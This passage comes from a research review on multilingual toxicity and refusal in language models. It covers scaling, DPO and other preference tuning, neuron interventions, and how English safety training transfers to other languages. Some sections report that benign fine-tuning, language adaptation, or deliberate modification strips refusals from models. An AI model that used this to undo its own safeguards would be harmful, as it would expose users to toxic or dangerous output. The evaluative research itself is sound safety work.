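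The researchers offer several possible reasons for the irregular pattern. Developers may tune the training settings less carefully for small models. The reward model that rates answers during training may have been trained on larger models' answers, so its ratings may suit small models less well. It may also be harder to train harmful behaviour out of small models.

Size had no consistent effect on the gap between languages either. Tulu 2-DPO was more toxic in Italian than in the other four languages, by 0.026 at 7B but only 0.010 at 70B. In Llama 2 Chat, the gap stayed at about 0.01. The instruction-tuned versions of Swallow, a family of models for Japanese, became slightly less toxic with size, from 0.159 at 7B to 0.145 at 70B.

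Bloomz covers more languages and sizes, though its developers tuned it to follow instructions and not specifically for safety. From 560M to 7.1B parameters, its average toxicity rose by 0.040 in high-resource languages, 0.012 in medium-resource languages and 0.059 in low-resource languages. Most of the rise came before 2B, as in Pythia. But the smallest Bloomz model wrote very short continuations, so the start of each curve is unreliable.

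### Newer models

Recent evidence on toxic text is thin and mostly in English. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that, when given prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about implicit toxicity, Llama 3.2 3B wrote toxic responses 33.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 39.5%. This is consistent with toxicity rising slightly with size, but the two models are also from different versions of Llama. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the 8B and 70B chat versions of Apertus, a family of open models, both scored 0.2 on a subset of RealToxicityPrompts. When scores are that low, the test can hardly show a difference between sizes.

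There is more evidence on refusals, and in English it mostly shows larger models giving fewer harmful answers. The 70B Apertus model gave harmful answers to 10.3% of the direct requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 16.2% for the 8B model. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.27 between model size and the number of harmful answers to programming requests. That correlation is much stronger than 0.015, but size still accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

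The results differ in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested both Apertus models on two sets of harmful requests, one in 60 languages and the other in 44. They also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

| Test | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: harmful answers, original English | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| HarmBench: harmful answers, translated | 10.1% | 13.0% |
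| HarmBench: over-refusal | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| WildGuard: harmful answers, original English | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| WildGuard: harmful answers, translated | 10.5% | 14.2% |
| WildGuard: over-refusal | 12.2% | 7.5% |

The larger model was at least as safe as the smaller one in English but less safe in translation, so the gap between its English and translated results was wider on both tests. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so it may have been more likely to answer requests of any kind. When requests used local names and groups, the larger model gave harmful answers about half as often on HarmBench (6.0% against 12.2%) but did slightly worse on WildGuard. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't remove the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

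*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tests models that process both pictures and text, in ten languages. In the Qwen2.5-VL version of the Qwen family, the unsafe-response rate fell from 55% at 3B parameters to 38% at 7B, and larger models were safer in every language. The researchers argue that scaling helps English and Chinese more than the other eight languages. For requests whose harmful content was in the text, the gap between the two groups grew from 2.5 to 11.9 percentage points, but these figures, their most striking, compare successive versions of Qwen, which differ in much more than size.

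The results for larger models allow a better comparison within each version. In Qwen3-VL, the gap averaged 11.9 points for the 2B to 8B models and was 20.3 points for the 32B model, which was much safer than the smaller models in English and Chinese but barely safer in the other languages. In Qwen2.5-VL, the gap shrank from 7.0 points for the 3B and 7B models to 2.8 points for the 72B model. Judging by how round the percentages are, the researchers gave the larger models only a few hundred requests in English and Chinese, so the shrinkage could be due to chance. The widening in Qwen3-VL is probably too large to be due to chance.

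*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) suggests the opposite. It reports safety scores from 0 to 1 for English and for an average of four languages, including English. With English removed from the averages, Llama 3 8B scored about 0.11 lower in the other three languages than in English, while Llama 3.3 70B scored the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 0.16, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more capable model, lost 0.04. However, the Llama models are from different versions, and Google hasn't published the sizes of the Gemini models. Qwen3-235B lost about 0.09 despite being much larger than either Llama model.

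### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured toxicity across many languages while varying only model size. Pythia allows that controlled comparison only in English, and the multilingual comparisons either change other factors along with size or cover too few sizes.

Such a study would need base models of at least five or six sizes, from about 100M to 70B, trained on the same multilingual text in the same order. Below any plateau, researchers could fit a line for each language:

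average toxicity = a + b × log(size).

Here, a is the language's general level of toxicity and b is how fast toxicity rises with model size. If b differed between languages, the toxicity gap between them would change with size. A constant classifier error in one language would change a but not b. The researchers would also have to record where each curve levels off. If toxicity is a long-tail phenomenon, the curves should level off at larger sizes in languages with less training text.

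The test should use both harmless and toxic prompts, matched across languages. Native speakers should check whether the small models write sensible text. The researchers would then give models of every size the same safety training and repeat the test, adding harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Even identical training can affect larger and smaller models differently. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained Llama models to refuse, the larger models lost less general knowledge and fluency than the smaller ones.

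A cheaper first step would be to test BLOOM, the existing base family from which developers made Bloomz. It comes in the same five sizes and covers several of the benchmark's languages, including Hindi and Indonesian. The results would show whether the Pythia curve also appears outside English in models that haven't been tuned.

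## What do instruction tuning and preference tuning change?

Tuning makes most models much less toxic, and instruction tuning alone often accounts for most of the drop. In PolygloToxicityPrompts, base models had an average toxicity of 0.281. Jain and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models (d = 0.40) and preference-tuned models (d = 0.43) were both less toxic than base models, while the two tuned groups hardly differed (d = 0.02). Standard deviations were roughly 0.2, so an effect size of 0.4 is a drop of about 0.08, four times GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap between low-resource and high-resource languages.

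The three groups contain different models, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The base group includes the eight Pythia models, which the researchers tested only in English, while they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a preference-tuned model, in all 17 languages. The models also differ in size and pretraining data, and either difference could raise or lower a group's average.

### The same model before and after tuning

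Pairs of models with the same starting point give a better comparison. Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 tuned on instructions, is especially useful because its developers released it both with and without further preference tuning by DPO. The MPT scores are for English, the Swallow scores are for Japanese, and the rest cover English, French, German and Spanish.

| Starting model | Tuning added | Average toxicity | Toxicity probability |
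|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Instruction and PPO (Llama 2 Chat) | 0.271 → 0.093 | 48.1% → 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Instruction (Tulu 2) | 0.271 → 0.087 | 48.1% → 12.0% |
| Tulu 2 7B | DPO | 0.087 → 0.096 | 12.0% → 9.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Instruction (Tulu 2) | 0.298 → 0.135 | 50.7% → 24.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | DPO | 0.135 → 0.108 | 24.4% → 14.3% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | Instruction and DPO (Zephyr) | 0.303 → 0.173 | 47.6% → 29.3% |
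| Swallow 7B | Instruction | 0.311 → 0.159 | 52.0% → 45.4% |
| MPT 7B | Instruction | 0.285 → 0.287 | 44.3% → 45.2% |

Instruction tuning alone lowered Llama 2 7B's average toxicity to 0.087, slightly below that of Llama 2 Chat, which also had preference tuning. But the instruction-tuned model, Tulu 2 7B, still wrote at least one toxic continuation for 12% of the prompts, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2 Chat. Preference tuning with DPO then lowered this share for both sizes of Tulu 2, even though the 7B model's average toxicity rose a little. Preference tuning may therefore mainly reduce rare toxic outputs, which have little effect on an average over mostly harmless text.

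The last two rows show that instruction tuning doesn't reliably reduce toxicity. In Swallow it halved the average, but nearly half of the prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. In MPT it changed almost nothing.

### Copying the tone of the prompt

Tuning also weakens the correlation between the toxicity of a prompt and that of its continuation. The correlation was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for instruction-tuned models and 0.49 for preference-tuned models. Squared, these figures mean that the prompt's score accounts for about 42%, 19% and 24% of the variation in continuation scores, respectively.

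It is surprising that preference-tuned models followed the prompt more closely than instruction-tuned ones, so Jain and colleagues separated mild prompts from highly toxic ones:

| Models | Mild prompts | Highly toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Preference-tuned | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The difference comes from the mild prompts, where matching the tone is harmless. The researchers conclude that preference-tuned models are better protected against highly toxic prompts, but these figures only weakly support that. The correlations of 0.16 and 0.18 are almost the same, and a model that answered every toxic prompt with equally vile text would also have a correlation of zero. The average toxicity of each group's continuations of highly toxic prompts would be better evidence.

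### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO. Suppose that the prompt x is "The referee last night was". The preferred continuation, y_w, is "inconsistent in the second half", and the rejected one, y_l, is a string of insults. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

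- **π(y_w|x)** is the probability that the model gives to the whole harmless continuation, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
- **π_ref(y_w|x)** is the same probability in the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. The log of the ratio starts at zero and becomes positive once the harmless continuation is more likely than it used to be.
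- **The second log** does the same for the insults. It becomes negative once they are less likely than they used to be, and subtracting a negative number increases the total in the square brackets.
- **β** controls how much a given change counts. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference model is enough to bring the loss down, so the model stays closer to where it started.
- **σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)** turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which is the implied probability that a rater prefers the harmless continuation. The negative log of this number is near zero when the probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls.

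At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the harmless continuation twice as likely and the insults a quarter as likely. The bracket becomes log 2 − log ¼ = 2.08. With β = 0.1, σ(0.208) is 0.55 and the loss is 0.59. When the bracket reaches 30, the loss is about 0.05.

Each training step raises the log probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. The step is weighted by how badly the model still ranks the pair. This weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 when the bracketed term is 30. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model's text degenerate.

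The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. It would also be 0.59 if the harmless continuation became half as likely and the insults a sixteenth as likely. The lost probability would go to other continuations, which might also be toxic, since no term in the formula measures toxicity. Whether the model also avoids insults that weren't in the training pairs, including those in other languages, depends on how well it generalises.

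In PPO, the model writes new answers during training and a separate reward model scores them, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method of the same name that needs only a label of good or bad for each text instead of pairs. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposes IPO, which replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, so that training aims for a fixed value of the bracket, 1/(2β), instead of an ever larger one.

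In theory, IPO's fixed target could matter for toxicity. When raters always prefer one text to another, as they might with a polite sentence and a slur, DPO's ideal solution gives the rejected text a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard this as overfitting, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer has any effect. With β = 0.1, IPO's target is an increase of 5 in the log-odds of the harmless text against the toxic one, which raises the odds about 150-fold. DPO might therefore suppress known insults more strongly, but with a higher risk of damaging the model in other ways. In practice, developers stop training long before DPO reaches its ideal solution, which makes the two methods more alike.

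### Does the choice of method matter?

To compare tuning methods fairly, Jain and colleagues tested models that shared a starting point and training data. Three were versions of the 1.1B-parameter TinyLlama. The others came from the Archangel suite, which Ethayarajh and colleagues built from the 7B and 13B versions of the first Llama model. The method made little difference (d below 0.1). TinyLlama averaged 0.301 with DPO, 0.299 with IPO and 0.301 with KTO, and the Archangel models ranged from 0.266 to 0.292.

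These scores are about as high as the average for untuned models. The published results don't include TinyLlama or the first Llama model before tuning, so the effect of tuning on them is unknown, but the tuned models' scores are far above Llama 2 Chat's 0.093. The tuned models also matched the tone of their prompts, as base models do, with correlations of 0.68 for Archangel and 0.74 for TinyLlama. If none of the methods lowered toxicity much in these models, the similar scores don't show that the methods would work equally well in models where tuning does lower toxicity.

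The version of PPO in the Archangel suite was also unusual. It used no reward model, and the language model wrote no new answers during training. Every preferred text got a reward of +1 and every rejected text −1. Ethayarajh and colleagues call it "PPO (offline)" and concede that even this name is imprecise. They also found that in models of up to 7B parameters, preference tuning gave almost no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, with GPT-4 judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about PPO as large developers use it, and it covers IPO only in a very small model.

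The Archangel models may also have hidden a general difference between instruction tuning and preference tuning. If the preference-tuned group included them, about a dozen models with scores near 0.28 raised its average.

### Do the preference data matter more?

Jain and colleagues infer from the similar scores that the preference data may matter more than the method. They varied the method but not the data, so their experiment can't test this. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied both in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

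They started from the instruction-tuned Tulu 2 13B and applied DPO with 14 different preference datasets. Their safety score combines two English tests. One measures how often a model writes toxic text about particular groups, and the other whether it refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar. The score was 91.8 before preference tuning and between 58.1 and 93.1 after it, depending on the dataset. They then trained models with DPO and PPO on the same data:

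| Preference data | Safety with DPO | Safety with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 |

This mostly supports the inference, although the wide range of results comes from two datasets, both from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote for the better of two models' answers. The other twelve datasets gave scores within 3.6 points of one another. The method also mattered on the 2023 Arena data, where PPO was 12 points ahead of DPO. On the other four datasets where both methods were tested, PPO was on average 0.2 points behind. The choice of method seems to matter for safety only if the data are bad.

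Ivison and colleagues suggest that the Arena volunteers prefer more toxic answers. The volunteers may also just dislike refusals, and the combined score can't separate the two preferences. In this experiment, preference data lowered the score far more than it raised it, and even the best of the 14 datasets added only 1.3 points. The instruction-tuned model was already near the top of the scale, so there was little room for improvement.

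It is less clear which part of the data matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a 2025 study, concludes that the quality of the preferred answers affects the results much more than the quality of the rejected ones. If that holds for toxicity, improving the civil answers would help more than collecting more toxic ones to reject. But when Ivison and colleagues built datasets from the answers of strong, middling and weak models, the models trained on them scored 90.1, 91.5 and 90.4 for safety. Answers from stronger models didn't make the trained models safer, perhaps because a better-written answer isn't necessarily more civil.

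### Human or AI feedback

Developers can collect preferences from people or, more cheaply, have another language model choose between answers. Jain and colleagues compared Google's own tuned version of Gemma 7B, trained on human preferences, with Zephyr Gemma, a version trained on AI preferences. Zephyr Gemma was less toxic than Google's version in English but more toxic in other languages.

The overall difference is tiny. Across English, French, German and Spanish, Google's version averaged 0.133 and Zephyr Gemma 0.136, with toxicity probabilities of 17.6% and 17.2% respectively. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the feedback's source, because there is only one model on each side and the two had different developers and training data. Zephyr Gemma's developers used DPO, which the researchers think may have weakened it in languages other than English. Both sets of preferences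 were in English only, so the results in other languages may depend more on what each model retained from earlier training than on who judged the answers.

The researchers also warn that the English result may partly reflect how they measured toxicity. A language model that judges answers may rate toxicity more like Perspective API than like a person. Training on its choices would then teach a model to avoid what Perspective API detects, such as swear words, but not veiled insults. People would have to rate the two models' English continuations to settle this.

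### How easily the gain is lost

Many people download a tuned model and train it further for uses such as customer service or to work in another language. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested how this further training affects toxicity in six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They used 2,400 English prompts, most from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier that detects abuse aimed at groups, so their percentages aren't comparable with those from PolygloToxicityPrompts.

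The study trained each developer-tuned model for one pass through Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. It used LoRA, which needs little compute because it changes only a small set of parameters, and ran on a single modest GPU. The table shows the share of toxic outputs at each stage, except for the base versions of Microsoft's Phi models, which Microsoft hasn't released.

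| Model | Base | Developer's tuned version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 lost almost 90% of the gains from their developers' tuning, and Gemma 2B became more toxic than its base version. Only Llama 2 didn't get worse, but it started with the highest toxicity rate.

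Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training or pick up the style of the new data. Forgetting should return their toxicity rates to those of the base versions, while picking up the style should make the rates similar to one another. The rates did become more alike, ranging from 0.6% to 6.3% before tuning on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. But the base versions' rates weren't far apart either, so both explanations fit most of the results. The exception is Gemma 2B, which became more toxic than its base version, and forgetting alone wouldn't cause that.

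The researchers also tested popular models that other people had adapted and shared online, several of them for other languages. On the 1,000 most toxic prompts, 7.2% of the outputs of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were toxic. A version adapted to German produced fewer toxic outputs (5.7%) and one adapted to Chinese produced more (10.2%). Across all the prompts, an Italian version of Phi-3.5 produced slightly more toxic outputs than Microsoft's original (4.8% against 3.9%) and a Japanese version produced slightly fewer (3.6%). The effect of adapting a model to another language was therefore hard to predict, even in English. The test doesn't show how toxic the German model is in German or the Chinese one in Chinese. None of the adapted models came with published safety results.

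An altered version of Gemma 2 again shows that toxicity and refusal are separate. It had been modified to stop refusing requests, but its toxicity rate was 0.8%, hardly above the original's 0.6%. By contrast, the similarly altered Llama model that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested answered most harmful questions.

Newer studies mostly measure harmful answers instead of toxic text, and they also find that models become less safe after harmless training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B gave more unsafe responses after training on maths problems, sentiment labels or code, and treats this as forgetting. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead proposes that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that triggers refusals. If so, the model still has what it needs to refuse, which would explain why developers can restore its safety. This explanation may not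 cover the loss in toxicity tests, where a model often has nothing to refuse.

Adapting a model to a new language carries the same risk. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training on new or artificial languages weakened safety even though all the data were harmless. Speakers of languages that large developers neglect are the most likely to need such adaptation.

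Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They trained Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on harmless data translated into nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold in some settings, depending on the languages of the training data and the test. Training in languages other than English often changed the models' internal signals less than training in English did, yet it tended to make the models comply too readily or refuse too much. These shifts didn't correspond to changes in general ability, so a developer who tested only general ability, or tested safety only in English, could miss them.

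The size of such losses is uncertain. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety results varied a surprising amount even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Guard models used as judges can also add errors. If harmless training changes a model's style and the guard model reacts to the new style, safety will seem to have fallen when it hasn't. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tests for this by checking how a guard model scores fine-tuned models' answers to harmless prompts. To measure how their own fine-tuning affected safety, developers would need several training runs and a similar check in each language.

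## Does safety training in English carry over to other languages?

Safety training in English partly carries over to other languages. Models trained on English examples to avoid toxic text have also become less toxic in 16 other languages, although the gains are smaller in some, such as Hindi and Korean. The models also often write less fluently afterwards. Training to refuse harmful requests carries over less well, especially to languages with very little training text, such as Hausa and Igbo. Avoiding insults may transfer more easily because a model can do it without identifying the purpose of a request. But researchers have tested the two kinds of training in different languages, which could explain much of the difference.

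### Training in English, testing in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts and no data in any other language. Each prompt came with a non-toxic continuation for the model to prefer and a toxic one to reject. They then had each model write 25 continuations, of 20 tokens each, for each prompt they took from RTP-LX in the 17 languages that Perspective API can score, including English.

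The table shows averages over the 17 languages before and after training. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to another model, here mT5-XL, so a lower value means more fluent text. The last column measures diversity as the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
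| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 0.121 → 0.028 | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 0.122 → 0.033 | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 0.139 → 0.054 | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 0.142 → 0.061 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 0.184 → 0.063 | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 0.150 → 0.062 | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

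Improvement in English alone can't explain these drops, because English is only one of the 17 languages in each average. Even if mGPT had written nothing toxic in English after training, its toxicity probability in the other 16 languages would average only 4.1%. The two Llama models also improved, although their pretraining data are mostly English.

Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in the 7B and 8B models to QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA that trained less than 2% of the parameters. As a check, they trained BLOOM 1.7B for the same number of steps with QLoRA and with all parameters updated, and the QLoRA version stayed more toxic. This supports their explanation, but they didn't fully train any of the larger models, so size may still play a part.

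Perplexity rose by between 13% and 37%. The two fully trained models, mGPT and BLOOM 1.7B, had the largest increases as well as the largest drops in toxicity. In tests of five learning rates on mGPT, higher rates lowered toxicity more but also raised perplexity more. Some of the increase may come from the drop in toxicity rather than a loss of quality. More abuse is often the most predictable continuation of a toxic prompt, so a polite continuation gets a higher perplexity even if it is well written.

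Diversity fell in the Llama models and especially in Aya-23, but it hardly changed in BLOOM. General knowledge also seemed to remain intact. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese all changed by less than one percentage point.

### How a neuron can affect several languages at once

A language model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. One part of each layer, the MLP, adds the following to a token's vector x:

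MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ = g(kⱼ · x)

- **kⱼ** is the key vector of neuron j. The product kⱼ · x is large when x contains the pattern that the neuron detects.
- **aⱼ** is the neuron's activation. The function g keeps large positive values and reduces negative ones to nearly zero.
- **vⱼ** is the value vector, a fixed direction that the neuron adds to x in proportion to its activation.

After the last layer, the model computes each token's score by multiplying the final vector by that token's vector. A neuron therefore raises the scores of all tokens whose vectors point in roughly the same direction as its value vector. Suppose the product of a neuron's value vector and the vector for an English insult is 0.8. Ignoring later layers, an activation of 5 adds 4 to the insult's score, which makes it about 55 times as likely relative to a token that the neuron doesn't affect. An activation of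 1 makes it only about twice as likely. If the Spanish and Russian words for the insult have similar vectors, lowering this activation makes all three words less likely.

Li and colleagues looked for such neurons among the 196,608 in mGPT. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, on about 160,000 English comments. The probe was right 94% of the time on comments it hadn't seen. But about 90% of the training comments were harmless, so a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would be right about 90% of the time on a similar mix.

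The researchers then picked the 100 neurons whose value vectors pointed closest to the probe's toxic direction. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. To see what these 36 do, the researchers listed the tokens that each value vector promotes most. One promotes "porn" and "sex" along with sexual words in Malay, Arabic and Russian. Others promote words about corruption, crime or political scandal in several languages.

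The set isn't purely toxic, however. The researchers couldn't assign a toxic theme to at least 13 of the 36 neurons. They labelled another as sexual, but many of the words it promotes just mean "woman", "girl" or "female" in various languages. Suppressing that neuron might make a model write less about women, which a toxicity score wouldn't show.

To test whether the neurons cause toxic text, Li and colleagues changed their activations while the model was writing. Raising the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content turned harmless continuations of "I want to" into obscene ones in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO also lowered the neurons' average activation in every language, although the researchers had identified them using only English text. They conclude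 that English training works in other languages because it suppresses neurons that the languages share.

The intervention shows that these neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO works mainly through them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in English, using the same 24,576 pairs and four models. In each original model, they set the activations of the most toxic neurons to their values after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, while changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488.

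According to Yang and colleagues, most of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from small changes spread across all the MLP neurons. Some neurons push the text towards toxicity a little less, and others push it away from toxicity a little more. When they copied the changes in all the neurons that contributed to the reduction, toxicity fell about as far as with DPO, or further.

The two findings are compatible if Li and colleagues suppressed their 36 neurons more strongly than DPO does. In that case, the explanation based on a few shared toxic neurons is too simple, but the broader idea may still be right. English DPO lowered toxicity in other languages, so at least some of its changes must affect several languages, whether they are in 36 neurons or thousands.

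### Why some languages gain less

A neuron that responds to English abuse will respond to Korean abuse only if the model represents the two similarly. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with a test called bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts that RTP-LX has in every language and compared the model's internal vectors for them. Retrieval succeeds if a Korean prompt's vector is closer to that of its English version than to those of the other 199 English prompts.

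The correlation between the share of successful retrievals and the percentage drop in expected maximum toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 in BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 in BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 in Llama 2 7B. In mGPT, retrieval accounts for about half of the variance in the toxicity drop across languages. This estimate is rough because there are so few languages, and the true correlation in mGPT could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

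Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Swedish gained most from English training, and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech gained least. Jain and colleagues also found highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech, so English training may help least in the languages where models are most toxic. The four languages with the smallest gains also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so retrieval accuracy may partly reflect the amount of training text.

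Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, trained newer models on the same English pairs, tested them on RTP-LX, and compared several possible predictors of the drop in toxicity in each language. A language's share of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, predicted the drop moderately well in every model except the Aya ones, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in absolute value. The Aya models may be exceptions because their developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages.

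Similarity between sentence vectors predicted the drop only in Gemma 2 9B and its base version. In Aya Expanse, the relationship was reversed. This isn't an exact replication, because Neplenbroek and colleagues measured how close the vectors of translated sentences are, rather than retrieval accuracy, which is how often the closest match is the right one. Still, the results suggest that retrieval accuracy helps predict the drop in some models but not all. Grammar, geography and language family didn't significantly predict the gain in any model.

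### Side effects and methods that backfire

In Neplenbroek and colleagues' main tests, DPO training in English lowered toxicity in the instruction-tuned versions of Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To see what else had changed, they had the models continue harmless sentences such as "The door was already open." The two Aya models became less fluent in other languages, and Llama 3.1 more often switched out of the prompt's language. Toxicity fell most in these three models.

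The sentences were harmless, so the loss of fluency here can't be due to polite text being an unlikely continuation of abuse. The changes in language can't explain the drop in toxicity either, since the researchers scored only continuations in the prompt's language. In one example of the trade-off, Llama 3.1 continued a toxic German prompt politely after training, but not in German. Diversity rose in these tests, whereas it had fallen in several of the models that Li and colleagues trained.

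The trained models often treated an abusive prompt as a quotation. Given a stream of obscenities, the original Aya Expanse produced more of them, while the trained version presented the prompt as a family's message in a news story. In a Spanish example from Li and colleagues, the trained mGPT similarly closed the quotation and moved on to a news report. The original models sometimes did this too, so DPO may work partly by making it more common. Treating the prompt as a quotation lowers the toxicity of the continuation even when the output contains no objection to the prompt.

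Neplenbroek and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models only on good examples, and toxicity in other languages rose. This happened both with 95,000 non-toxic English comments from news sites and with just the preferred continuations from the DPO pairs. The rejected examples therefore seem essential to reducing toxicity, at least in this dataset.

In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about this simpler method. They fine-tuned four models on only 300 neutral sentences in one language, then had the models complete toxic sentences in nine languages. The table shows their results for Aya Expanse 8B, which had an average toxicity of 22 on a scale from 0 to 100 before fine-tuning. A minus sign means the model became less toxic.

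| Training language | Change in the same language | Average change in the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −8.4 | −10.0 |
| German | −2.7 | −9.7 |
| Arabic | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| Amharic | −4.4 | −0.8 |
| Russian | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Ukrainian | +6.8 | +1.9 |
| English | −1.8 | +2.7 |
| Chinese | +15.3 | +6.5 |
| Hindi | +6.8 | +8.5 |

Training in Spanish or German clearly helped, but training in English made the model slightly more toxic in other languages, and training in any of four languages made it more toxic even in that language. Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on a shared script and on how much of the pretraining data is in each language. This doesn't fit the results for English, which has the most data and the same script as Spanish and German. It also doesn't fit the finding that Spanish training lowered toxicity in Hindi by 16 points, more than twice as much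 as in German.

The results may depend more on the sentences used than on the languages. With only 300 examples per language, a slightly more formal or polite set could change the outcome. Perspective API doesn't officially support Amharic or Ukrainian, so the scores in those two languages are especially doubtful. The study is better evidence that plain fine-tuning is unpredictable than that some languages are good sources of safety training.

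### Refusals carry over less well

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to teach the base version of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Five have plenty of training text (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five have little (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). The researchers machine-translated HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between answers, so that the model had the same safety examples in every language.

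The researchers tried fine-tuning on the good answers alone and then adding PPO. They also tested Meta's chat version of the model. The table shows the share of harmful answers, excluding answers unrelated to the request.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned on good answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
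| Fine-tuned, then PPO | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

The base model answered most harmful requests in every language, so there was almost no gap between the two groups of languages. Training created the gap by reducing harmful answers more in one group than in the other.

This result weakens the earlier inference that a gap appearing only during tuning points to missing safety data, because each language had the same amount. Shen and colleagues conclude that the cause lies in pretraining. A model that has seen little Hausa can't learn much from safety examples in Hausa, so a shortage of pretraining text may stay hidden until developers try to make the model safe.

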